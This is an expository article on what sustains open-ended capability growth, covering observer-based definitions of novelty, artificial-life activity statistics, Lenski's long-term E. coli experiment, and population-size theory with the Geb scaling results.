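# What sustains open-ended capability growth in learning systems, and what that means for control

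## What open-ended growth is and how it is told apart from a plateau

A system shows open-ended growth if it keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can learn from. Biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for about four billion years, is the standard example, and human technology is another. Most systems that learn or evolve improve for a while and then reach a plateau, where running them longer yields no further gain, or only repetition and noise. Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving populations inside computers, have studied the difference for decades. Machine-learning researchers took it up later because they want to know whether an AI system can go on discovering things after it has absorbed the data that people collected for it.

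Evolution and machine learning use much the same loop of producing variants, testing them and keeping some. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, divides this loop into three processes that every evolutionary system must implement in some way. It must generate an individual's behaviour from a genetic description, evaluate that behaviour to decide which individuals reproduce, and reproduce the successful ones with variation. In FunSearch, an AI system that looks for new mathematics, a language model writes altered versions of earlier programs, an automatic check scores them, and the model works from the good ones in the next round. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, fits the pattern a little more loosely. The variants are the answers the model samples, the reward is the test, and "keeping" an answer means adjusting the network so that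 similar answers become more likely.

The loop alone does not prevent a plateau. In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) concluded from sixty years of work on digital organisms that variation, inheritance and differential reproduction were not enough, and that most systems soon stopped producing anything qualitatively new. Explanations of what makes the difference often cite four factors. Population size is the number of individuals, agents or program variants that exist and are tested at one time. Environmental coupling is two-way influence between the learners and their surroundings, including rivals that adapt and information that enters from outside. Selection pressure is how strongly, and by what test, the system keeps and copies some variants over others. Variation is the supply of new variants, whether by mutation, recombination,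 sampling or deliberate redesign. Judging the effect of any of these factors requires a way to tell whether growth is happening at all.

### A definition that needs an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to some observer. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as an organism, a game strategy, a scientific paper or a saved version of an AI agent. The observer builds a statistical model of the artifacts seen so far and uses it to predict later ones. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is.

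Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate the two conditions, which fit into a compact notation. Write $L_t(u)$ for the loss, averaged over chance, that an observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts incurs on the artifact at a later time $u$. Novelty is then

$$\text{for every } t \text{ and every } u > t, \text{ some } v > u \text{ has } L_t(v) > L_t(u).$$

Freeze the observer at time $t$, so that it learns nothing more, and pick any later artifact. Somewhere further on there is another that the frozen observer predicts even worse. The loss need not rise at every step, and it need not rise without limit either, since ever smaller increases would satisfy the formula. Learnability is

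$$L_s(u) < L_t(u) \text{ whenever } t < s < u.$$

Here, observers with histories of different lengths predict the same artifact, and the one with the longer history predicts it better. Taken literally, this condition is very strict, because every addition to the history has to improve the prediction. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which more history is unlikely to make the prediction worse.

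The first example is a machine that rolls a fair die and prints the results. An observer who has seen only a few rolls might believe that sixes come up a quarter of the time and the other faces 15% each. Under that belief, the observer's expected loss on the usual logarithmic score is 2.61 bits for both the next roll and the millionth. Later rolls are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the output lacks novelty. It is learnable for a time, as seeing more rolls brings the loss down towards 2.58 bits, after which there is nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a television showing static. They add a television that occasionally switches to an arbitrary new kind of static. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but watching the earlier kinds doesn't help predict the next one, so the output lacks learnability.

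A solver that converges fails differently, because its output stops changing. A program that prints the shortest tour of fifty cities it has found so far may well produce surprising tours early on. Once it finds the best tour, it prints the same one forever, and no later printout can be harder to predict than the one before. AdA, a 2023 agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, is a real example. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. They call such a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month.

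One example of a system that meets both conditions is a research laboratory, as seen by a student who reads its papers. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find it hard to predict Maxwell's equations and even harder to predict quantum mechanics, but each paper makes the next easier to understand. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, met both conditions for as long as its terrains had room to vary. Mutation produced unexpected courses, but each mutation was small, so a course's ancestors were a good guide to it.

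A random walk passes the tests for both novelty and learnability, though nobody would call it inventive. Suppose a point moves one unit left or right at random every second, and we score an observer's predictions by squared distance. An observer who has seen the walk up to some moment can do no better than guess that the point stays put, and the expected loss after $k$ more steps is exactly $k$. This loss grows without limit as $k$ increases, so the walk is novel. An observer who has watched for longer is fewer steps away from any given future position and has a smaller expected loss, so the walk is learnable. Hughes and colleagues use the loss function to define what is interesting, so what matters in an artifact is whatever the observer has chosen in advance to predict. Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends a good deal on the observer and what they care about.

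Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on the observer's knowledge and limits. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, would never seem novel to an oracle who already knew the perfect strategy. An average player would find it novel at first but soon stop learning from it, while an expert could follow it for longer. The categories also shift as AI changes. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues judged that language models trained on a fixed dataset were not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues placed agents with lasting memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones. Their concern is that artifacts judged safe today may not represent later ones.

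### Counting what persists

Artificial-life researchers had wanted something they could compute from a run's records. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity statistics in 1992, and Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned them into a test. The idea is that a useful innovation sticks around. The researcher picks a kind of component, such as a genotype or a family of species, and gives each one a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. If $a_i(t)$ is the count for component $i$ and $D(t)$ is the diversity, meaning the number of components present, then mean activity is

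$$\bar{A}_{cum}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t).$$

A further statistic, new activity, adds up only the counters that have just climbed high enough to suggest real usefulness, and divides by diversity.

Useless components can also persist by luck, so the threshold for significant activity has to take luck into account. To measure it, the researchers ran a neutral shadow beside the real simulation. The shadow had the same mutation rate and the same number and timing of births and deaths, but it picked at random who reproduced and who died, so how long a component persisted there did not depend on its usefulness. In one run of Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate, the real and shadow distributions crossed at an activity of about 210,000. A count above that level was more likely to come from the real run than from the shadow, so the researchers looked for new activity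 in a band around that level. They also subtracted the shadow's activity from Echo's before classifying anything.

| Long-term dynamics | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where Bedau and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction |
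| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

The columns have to be read together. Standish applied the test to a model ecology in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* and found that at very low mutation rates, activity grew without limit while diversity stayed constant. This happened because the ecology had lost its unviable species and the survivors were only getting older.

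The contrast between Echo and life on Earth is striking, but the comparison is not quite like for like. The fossil data, one set covering 7,111 families and another covering 3,358 families of marine animals, had no shadow run. Bedau and colleagues instead took a family's presence in the rocks as sufficient evidence that it was well adapted. Recent rocks are also better sampled than old ones, which inflates late diversity. Standish added a geographical explanation, with a rough calculation that splitting one supercontinent into six would multiply diversity about 3.5 times, a significant fraction of the growth since the Permian. The 1998 paper also defined "unbounded" narrowly. Its appendix counted only growth at least roughly proportional to time, so a quantity that rose as the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass every ceiling.

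An artificial system, Geb, eventually passed the test. Geb is a virtual world of at most four hundred organisms controlled by neural networks, and in *Passing the ALife test* Channon ran it for six million time steps. Total activity outgrew the shadow's, and new activity stayed positive. Channon then identified two problems with the test. The shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to mirror, so it eventually stops being a fair control. Mean activity is also a poor guide when diversity is capped, because a single component that never dies raises the mean indefinitely. When Channon used the median instead and removed the shadow's share, Geb's growth looked bounded, but Channon distrusted this result too because it relied on the same drifting shadow. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon reports that Geb later passed an enhanced version of the test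 and was the only system to have done so.

Researchers still use such statistics, which can mislead in similar ways. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a simulated continuous medium, dividing the activity scores by the total mass in each world reversed the comparison between versions of the model.

In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues give separate measurements on a continuum instead of sorting systems into open-ended and not. They point out that it is fairly easy to build a system that lands in the top class but matches nobody's idea of open-endedness. The toolbox starts with a persistence filter, which discards any component without living descendants a set number of generations later and usually takes less work than a shadow run. A short filter lets through some lineages that survived by chance, because without selection a well-mixed asexual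 population of $N$ individuals typically needs about $2N$ generations before its survivors all trace back to one ancestor.

Four measures are calculated from the components that pass the filter. Change counts the components that were absent from the previous sample, and novelty counts those absent from every earlier sample, so a population that cycles between two states has some change but zero novelty. To measure complexity, the researcher disables each site in a genome in turn and counts the sites whose loss lowers fitness. The complexity score is the highest count in the population. Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the types that pass the filter, $-\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the share of type $c$. Four equally common types score 2 bits. If one type makes up 97% of the population and the others 1% each, the score drops to 0.24 bits.

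Researchers have adapted these measures to newer systems, but the results need careful interpretation. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) tracks seven competing neural-network "species" on a grid and reports that several coexisted in nearly every frame. That rules out extinction and monoculture, but a system that had reached a plateau and remained active would show the same pattern. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes the toolbox as ambitious but applicable only to specific systems, and notes that the field has still not fully agreed on a definition.

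### Novelty, complexity and capability

Counting methods can all miss new kinds of things because someone has to decide beforehand what to count. A count of cell types would rise sharply when multicellular animals arose, but it would not record that a new kind of individual had appeared. Bedau and colleagues hoped that big innovations would also show up in lower-level statistics, as this one would.

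How serious the problem is depends on the kind of novelty. Taylor, building on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others, distinguishes three kinds. Exploratory novelty fits the existing description of the system, such as a simulated creature with longer legs than any before it. Expansive novelty requires a new description built from familiar concepts, such as a creature that walks when all its predecessors slithered. Transformational novelty adds a concept that the description lacked, such as flight in a world that had only movement on the ground. Unlike Banzhaf's group, Taylor counts endless exploration as open-ended, because a fixed space can be too large to exhaust. A genome of just 300 on-off sites has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He calls a system "effectively" open-ended if it never runs out of novelty in practice, even if it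 would in theory.

Taylor also concludes that Darwinian populations and selection explain only exploratory growth, while expansive and transformational growth depend on what the individuals are made of and on the laws of the world around them. If that is right, a larger population or a more discriminating test may only help a system explore a fixed space faster and reach its plateau sooner.

Novelty of any kind is also separate from complexity, and both are separate from capability, which is what the system can do when tested. Suppose selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros. The strings will lengthen for ever, and each will be a new adaptation, but they will never do anything. Channon gave this example at a 2015 workshop in York, as reported in *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues). *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes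 a model by Arend Hintze that keeps producing new entities that are statistically all much the same.

The pattern also appeared in *TerraLingua* (2026), which studied communities of language-model agents that left written artifacts for one another. In two experimental conditions, the agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate, but the complexity scores (0.63 and 0.60) were about the same as in the "Inert" condition (0.60). Later artifacts seldom built on the new ones, and the paper attributes the extra novelty to noise.

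Capability can rise without the other signs of open-ended growth. At the York workshop, Steen Rasmussen described simulations of a protocell, a minimal self-copying chemical system, whose evolution only improved its metabolic rate. Highly capable systems can also have serious weaknesses. Amateurs can learn simple strategies, found by adversarial search, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero. Hughes and colleagues use this example to show that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) tracked these three properties in one digital lineage and found them only loosely coupled.

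Some researchers would still include rising complexity in the definition of open-endedness. Channon made what seems a good objection to this at York, that nobody could then ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to rise, because complexity would rise by definition.

### What a finite run can show

A finite record can't prove whether growth will continue. Suppose one system gains one new ability a day, while another's total after $t$ days follows $1000(1 - e^{-t/1000})$, which can never pass 1,000. After ten days the totals are 10 and 9.95. Ordinary measurement noise would hide that difference, even though only the second system has a limit. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best one has a limit. This is better than judging a graph by eye, but it still assumes that the curve will hold beyond the data. A flat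 stretch doesn't prove that growth has ended either, because the next innovation may arrive after observation stops.

David Ackley's concept of indefinite scalability raises a different question, which experiments can at least begin to answer. If a system has hit a ceiling, does the ceiling rise when one of the system's physical limits, such as memory, available matter or population size, is raised? In an indefinitely scalable system it does so every time, without limit and without substantial redesign. There is a hint of this in AdA, where a larger agent and a larger set of tasks each let the system cope with a wider range of environments. Channon has tried the experiment on Geb, enlarging the world and the organisms' networks together. Channon et al. (2024), in *Editorial Introduction*, call faster growth of complexity in an indefinitely scalable system the most significant challenge ahead.

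Enlarging a system a finite number of times cannot prove indefinite scalability either, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend claiming only that a measure kept rising up to a stated number of generations, or that its maximum kept rising as the population grew to a stated size. For the same reason, they prefer the term "ongoing novelty" to "perpetual novelty".

The York participants disagreed about what to assume in the meantime. Some, including Simon McGregor, thought it sensible to assume, until someone finds the obstacle, that artificial systems are unbounded and may just need more time and larger worlds. Others thought the systems lacked some enabling condition that running them longer would not supply.

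## Adaptation in an unchanging environment: the long-term bacterial experiment

Some participants at the York workshop suspected that artificial systems stall only because nobody runs them for long enough. Bacteria can pass through thousands of generations in a year, so they can be used to test what time alone can do. In 1988 Richard Lenski started growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks, under conditions that have barely changed since. The flasks contain no viruses or other species, so any lasting improvement has to come from mutation, selection and interactions among the bacteria.

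In the daily routine that *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes, a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiply until they have used up the glucose, then stop growing until the next transfer. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through roughly 2,400 generations a year. The bacteria reproduce asexually and don't exchange genes, so all new variation comes from spontaneous mutation. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples, which it can later revive. The experiment has paused for moves and for the pandemic. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025 at 82,000 generations.

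The frozen samples let researchers compete bacteria against their own ancestors. They mix an evolved population with the ancestral strain in one flask and count both at the start and the end. A harmless genetic marker turns the colonies of one competitor red and leaves the other's white. If the evolved population grows from $E_0$ to $E_1$ cells and the ancestor from $A_0$ to $A_1$, after correcting for dilution, then relative fitness is

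$$w = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_0)}{\ln(A_1/A_0)}.$$

A fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved cells go through 1.7 doublings for each doubling of the ancestor in the same flask.

### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two simple curves to the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted values. The hyperbola is

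$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431},$$

where $t$ is the number of generations. As $t$ grows, the fraction approaches 0.7007, so fitness can never pass 1.7007. The power law is $w = (bt + 1)^a$, which with the fitted values becomes

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

It has no ceiling, but the small exponent makes it climb very slowly.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
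| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Under the power law, fitness rises by 0.46 in the first 10,000 generations, by 0.10 in the next 10,000, and by only 0.03 between generations 50,000 and 60,000. After the early generations, each further gain of about 7% takes as long as the whole experiment up to that point. Fitness would reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, more than a century after the start.

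Both curves fitted the data from all 50,000 generations well, but the power law fitted much better. When the researchers fitted the curves to only part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later gains accurately, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated them.

Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The samples came from nine of the twelve populations and competed against the same 40,000-generation strain, because small differences are easier to measure between well-matched competitors. The hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. They observed a gain of 5.1%, and average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals.

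This is good evidence against the particular ceiling in the hyperbola, but it can't rule out a higher one. The power law was also slightly off (p = 0.035), because it predicted too little growth. Although the power law has no ceiling, even millions of generations ahead it predicts growth rates that some other bacteria already reach. The pattern may not be limited to bacteria. Wiser (2015) found the same power-law dynamics in Avida, a digital world of self-copying computer programs.

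### Why the gains shrink

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also built a model of the evolving population in which two processes produce a power law. One is diminishing returns, where a beneficial mutation helps a fitter strain less than it would help a weaker one. The other is clonal interference, where beneficial mutations in different lineages compete.

Differentiating the fitted curve shows how strong their combined effect must be:

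$$\frac{dw}{dt} = ab\,w^{1 - 1/a} \approx 0.00049\,w^{-9.5}.$$

A population 10% fitter than the ancestor improves at about 40% of the ancestor's initial speed. At a fitness of 1.66, which the curve reaches at generation 40,000, the speed is below 1% of its initial value, but it does not reach zero at any fitness.

Clonal interference occurs because the bacteria reproduce asexually. Suppose one cell acquires a mutation that raises fitness by 5% and a cell in another lineage acquires one that raises it by 8%. In a sexual species, some descendants could inherit both. In these bacteria, the two lineages compete, and usually the 8% mutation wins and the 5% mutation disappears. A larger supply of mutations is therefore partly wasted, which is one reason a bigger population doesn't adapt faster in proportion to its size.

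Half of the populations evolved defects that raised their mutation rates, by roughly a hundredfold in the three that Lenski and colleagues included in their 2015 measurements. Those three had the highest fitness of the nine populations measured at every time point, as the model had predicted, but their lead was modest given how many extra mutations they had. Another population, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 and so, under diminishing returns, should have had the most room to improve, but it improved least. Lenski and colleagues suspect that early mutations, many of them caused by a mobile piece of DNA, left it with fewer ways to improve.

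Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, argue that the shape of the fitness curve is weak evidence about its cause. Gains would also slow if the bacteria were using up a fixed stock of useful mutations, even if no mutation affected the value of another. To separate the explanations, Good and Desai added counts of mutations from sequenced bacteria. By generation 40,000 there were about 60 mutations, of which they expected fewer than 30 to be neutral. Roughly half of all the mutations had arrived after generation 10,000, when fitness gains were already small.

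Many existing models could not match both records. One model that could match them has a brief early phase of diminishing returns, followed by a long period in which the range of available benefits stays constant. During that long period, fitness would rise slowly but at a steady rate. This would also fit the later competitions, which showed no slowing between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although the expected slowing was too small to detect reliably in those competitions.

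A more detailed simulation leaves the mechanism unsettled. In *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, Boffi, Guo and colleagues (2024) modelled 1,000 genes with random interactions between pairs, in populations that grew to 100 million cells each day. Stronger interactions slowed adaptation, but even with clonal interference the model could not produce a rise in fitness as slow as the one in Lenski's flasks. Boffi and colleagues suggest that interactions in real bacteria may have more structure than random pairs.

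### A new food source

The largest qualitative change came from citrate, which had been in the medium from the start. Each litre contains about 327 milligrams of citrate alongside 25 milligrams of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces the amount to a 1950 recipe for a penicillin-based screening method. Later laboratories copied the recipe even though they didn't need so much citrate.

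Around generation 31,000, a variant that could grow weakly on citrate appeared in one of the twelve populations. By generation 33,000, variants that grew better on citrate had evolved, and the population had increased several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by generation 66,000, although, as Lenski points out, billions of mutations had occurred in each.

Growth on citrate required several changes. The cells already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate across the membrane, but they did not switch it on when oxygen was present. A DNA rearrangement put the gene under the control of a different switch. Earlier in the population's history, this rearrangement alone would have been harmful. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes evidence that the population had since adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product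 of other cells, which changed its metabolism enough to make a little citrate useful. Further mutations then made growth on citrate efficient. Replay experiments, in which researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples, confirmed that the new ability depended on the population's history.

How rare the innovation is depends on the selection pressure. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that when researchers gave *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations, with the same general kind of genetic change as the variant in Lenski's flask. The two results are compatible because a poor citrate user gains only a slight advantage over its rivals when glucose is available, but is the only cell that can grow when it is not. The thirty-thousand-generation wait therefore shows how seldom the first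 steps were advantageous in Lenski's flask, and is a poor guide to how often the mutations occur.

The fitness curves leave this event out because Lenski and colleagues excluded the citrate-using population, whose new ecology made the standard competitions unsuitable. They also excluded two populations that no longer formed countable colonies. The smooth power law thus describes improvement at an existing way of life and does not cover the one clear new ability that evolved in the experiment.

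### An ecology in a constant flask

Researchers chose a low glucose concentration partly to keep the populations sparse, so that bacteria would be less likely to evolve ways of living off one another. The bacteria did so anyway in at least one population, where two lineages have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations even though both have continued to evolve. One is better at using the glucose, and the other is better at using the acetate that cells release into the medium.

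Sequencing showed that coexistence was more widespread. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, tracked mutations in all twelve populations by sequencing samples taken every 500 generations. Some populations split into groups of related lineages that lasted for more than 10,000 generations, while new mutations kept spreading within each group. In a population with a single way of life, a beneficial mutation should eventually spread to every cell or vanish. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* argues that clonal interference can hardly explain why the groups coexisted for so long, and that ecological interactions are the likelier cause. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that new groups took an average of about 16,000 generations to emerge.

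The researchers hold constant only what they supply to Lenski's flasks. The bacteria change the medium and then adapt to the changes, which is a weak form of environmental coupling. Lenski and colleagues doubt that this coupling explains the long rise in fitness, since adapting to current neighbours should not systematically improve performance against a distant ancestor. That seems reasonable for the overall trend, but adaptation to acetate helped make growth on citrate possible, so the coupling contributed to the experiment's most novel result.

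### Better than the ancestor, but at what?

Relative fitness compares two strains in one flask, and it can rise without the population as a whole producing more offspring. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) illustrates this with a habitat that can hold exactly two million individuals, half of them ancestral and half evolved. If the evolved type leaves 1.7 descendants for every one the ancestor leaves, it soon takes over. After that, each individual leaves one descendant on average, as each ancestor did before the evolved type appeared.

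Kokko's explanation separates the improvement in the organism from the change in its competitors. Let $W$ and $W'$ be the mean fitness of the ancestral and evolved types, let $E$ be a world full of ancestors and let $E'$ be a world full of the evolved type. Then

$$W'_{E'} - W_E = (W'_E - W_E) + (W'_{E'} - W'_E).$$

Selection makes the first bracket positive. The second is usually negative, because the evolved type now has to compete with others as good as itself. Their sum can therefore stay near zero while evolution continues. Similarly, each of Lenski's populations has to grow back a hundredfold after every transfer, in its thirtieth year as in its first.

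Kokko also objects to the common description of the bacteria as growing 70% faster than their ancestor. Grown on their own, evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells. This shows that $w$ does not measure total output, but it does not show that growth is slower, because a strain can use up the glucose sooner and still end the day with fewer cells. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes selection in such experiments for a shorter delay before growth resumes, and then for faster growth.

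A strain can beat its immediate predecessor and still lose to an earlier one. Lenski recalls a yeast experiment in which the second strain beat the first and the third beat the second, but the first beat the third. Hundreds of competitions between samples from one population of his bacteria showed no significant departure from a consistent ranking. The bacteria's rising fitness therefore reflects real improvement, though at a single unchanging task.

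Even so, the formula for $w$ might distort the trend. It divides the logarithm of one strain's growth by the logarithm of the other's, and Kokko points out that this ratio becomes meaningless if the ancestor stops growing or declines. Subtracting the logarithms instead avoids that problem and gives what Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, call fitness per growth cycle. Their fitness per generation is the ratio minus one.

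The choice between measuring fitness per cycle and per generation can matter a great deal. Fink and Manhart simulated a hypothetical case in which bacteria first reached their limits on delay and growth rate, and then only became less efficient at turning food into cells. Fitness per cycle levelled off, but fitness per generation kept rising, because it is divided by the ancestor's number of doublings, and the wasteful strain left the ancestor less food to double with. Fitness per generation could therefore make a real plateau look like endless progress. When they recalculated the data from Lenski's experiment, the long-term trend was the same under both measures, but the ranking of the twelve populations differed at almost every time point, and the two measures even gave different fittest populations. Comparisons between populations, including the apparent lead of those with high mutation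 rates, are therefore less certain than the rise in fitness they share.

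## Population size and how the population is connected

Lenski's twelve populations all get the same amount of food, so comparing them reveals little about what a larger population would gain. A larger population would produce more beneficial mutations, but clonal interference would waste some of them. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher calculated how much faster a larger asexual population would still adapt.

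### A thousand times more bacteria, twice the speed

In their model, $N$ is the number of individuals, $U$ is the rate at which each individual acquires beneficial mutations per generation, and $s$ is the amount each beneficial mutation adds to fitness. A mutation with $s = 0.01$ gives its carriers a 1% advantage per generation. The speed of evolution, $v$, is the rise in average fitness per generation.

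In a small population, $NU$ beneficial mutations arise in each generation. Most die out by chance while they have only a few carriers, and a fraction of about $s$ survive this stage. Each survivor then spreads to everyone and raises fitness by $s$, so

$$v = NUs^2.$$

This holds when each beneficial mutation has time to spread through the population before the next one starts to spread, which requires $NU$ to be much smaller than $1/\ln(Ns)$. With $s = 0.01$ and $U = 0.00001$, a population of 1,000 meets the condition. It gains one beneficial mutation about every 10,000 generations, and a population of 2,000 gains them twice as fast.

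In a much larger population, many lineages with different beneficial mutations rise at the same time and get in each other's way. The estimate for this case is

$$v \approx s^2\,\frac{2\ln(Ns) - \ln(s/U)}{\ln^2(s/U)},$$

which applies when $2\ln(Ns)$ is larger than $\ln(s/U)$. With the same $s$ and $U$ as before, it gives the following speeds.

| Population size | Beneficial mutations arising per generation | Speed $v$ | Generations per mutation gained |
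|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.000024 | 414 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.000034 | 296 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.000043 | 230 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.000053 | 188 |

A population of a billion adapts only about 2.2 times as fast as a population of a million. Each tenfold increase in size speeds up adaptation by the same small amount. Nearly all of the extra beneficial mutations are lost. In a population of 1,000, one beneficial mutation in 100 spreads to everyone, while in a population of a billion, about 1.9 million arise for each one that the average individual gains.

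Desai and Fisher explain this by looking at the fittest few individuals. Suppose these carry $q$ more beneficial mutations than the average individual, which gives them an advantage of $qs$. They multiply at that rate until one of their descendants acquires yet another beneficial mutation, which takes about $\ln(s/U)/(qs)$ generations. The front of the population then moves ahead by $s$, so its speed is

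$$v \approx \frac{qs^2}{\ln(s/U)}.$$

The average can only catch up when today's fittest group has grown from a handful of individuals to most of the population. Its advantage shrinks from $qs$ towards zero along the way, so it grows at an average rate of $qs/2$ and needs about $2\ln(Ns)/(qs)$ generations. The average rises by $qs$ in that time, which gives a speed of

$$v \approx \frac{(qs)^2}{2\ln(Ns)}.$$

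In the long run the front and the average must move at the same speed, so we can set the expressions for their speeds equal, which gives $q \approx 2\ln(Ns)/\ln(s/U)$. Substituting this into either expression gives the main formula except for the subtracted term, which comes from a more careful calculation. In the example, the fittest individuals are about 2.7 mutations ahead of the average in a population of a million and 4.7 ahead in a population of a billion.

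Only mutations that arise in individuals at or near the top of the fitness range last in the long run. Most individuals in a larger population have close to average fitness, and their descendants will die out whatever useful mutations they pick up. The extra individuals help only indirectly, because the fittest group takes longer to spread through a larger population, which gives its descendants more time to become fitter still.

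Population size and mutation rate are therefore not interchangeable in general, although they are in the formula for small populations. In a population of a million, raising $U$ tenfold makes adaptation 2.7 times as fast, which is a larger gain than from a thousandfold increase in population size but far short of the tenfold gain a small population would get. This fits the modest lead of the populations with high mutation rates in Lenski's experiment, though diminishing returns may also have held them back.

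In *The speed of evolution and maintenance of variation in asexual populations*, Desai, Fisher and Murray (2007) tested the theory by growing budding yeast on limited glucose at a range of population sizes and mutation rates. The results agreed with the logarithmic prediction but not with the simpler picture in which important mutations take over one at a time.

The formula does not account for plateaus, however, because it assumes that every beneficial mutation is equally beneficial, that the benefits add up and that the supply never runs out. Under these assumptions, fitness keeps rising without getting stuck or reaching a maximum, and population size affects only how fast it rises.

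The logarithm also depends on the model's assumption that the bacteria don't exchange genes. A large population gains more from its size when useful discoveries, such as beneficial mutations, can combine. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, gave *E. coli* a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that lets cells pass genes to one another. Gene exchange sped up adaptation about three times more at a high mutation rate than at a low one, as expected if its main benefit is to bring together mutations that would otherwise compete. In six of the lines with a high mutation rate, Cooper identified a beneficial mutation that took longer to spread when the bacteria could not exchange genes.

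### Two limits at once in Geb

A population's size might also affect how far it gets before it stops improving. Channon tested this in Geb, the virtual world of organisms controlled by neural networks. A square world with sides of length $L$ holds at most $L^2$ organisms. Channon used lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the maximum population ranged from 100 to 6,400, and capped the number of neurons in each organism at 20, 40, 80 or 160. Channon ran every combination 20 times.

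For each run, Channon recorded the complexity of the most complex organism, measured as the number of different genes involved in building its neural network. With the world's size fixed, raising the cap on neurons increased complexity by less and less, and eventually hardly at all. The same happened when the world grew and the cap stayed fixed. When both grew together, complexity kept rising across the whole range tested, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the scale.

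The simplest function that behaves like this is the smaller of two numbers. Channon used a smooth version of it called softmin,

$$\text{softmin}(x, y) = -\ln(e^{-x} + e^{-y}),$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of the world length and $y$ is the logarithm of the cap on neurons, $M$. Substituting these in gives a more readable form:

$$\text{complexity} \approx a + b\,\ln\!\left(\frac{LM}{L + M}\right),$$

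where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With a world length of 10 and a cap of 20 neurons, the fraction in brackets is 6.7. Raising the cap to 160 lifts it only to 9.4, and no cap, however high, can lift it past 10. Raising the world length to 80 along with the cap takes it to 53.3, exactly eight times where it began.

Raising the cap alone was not enough, so the rise in complexity wasn't just larger networks accumulating useless genes. Enlarging the world alone was not enough either, so it also wasn't just that the most complex organism in a larger population tends to be more complex.

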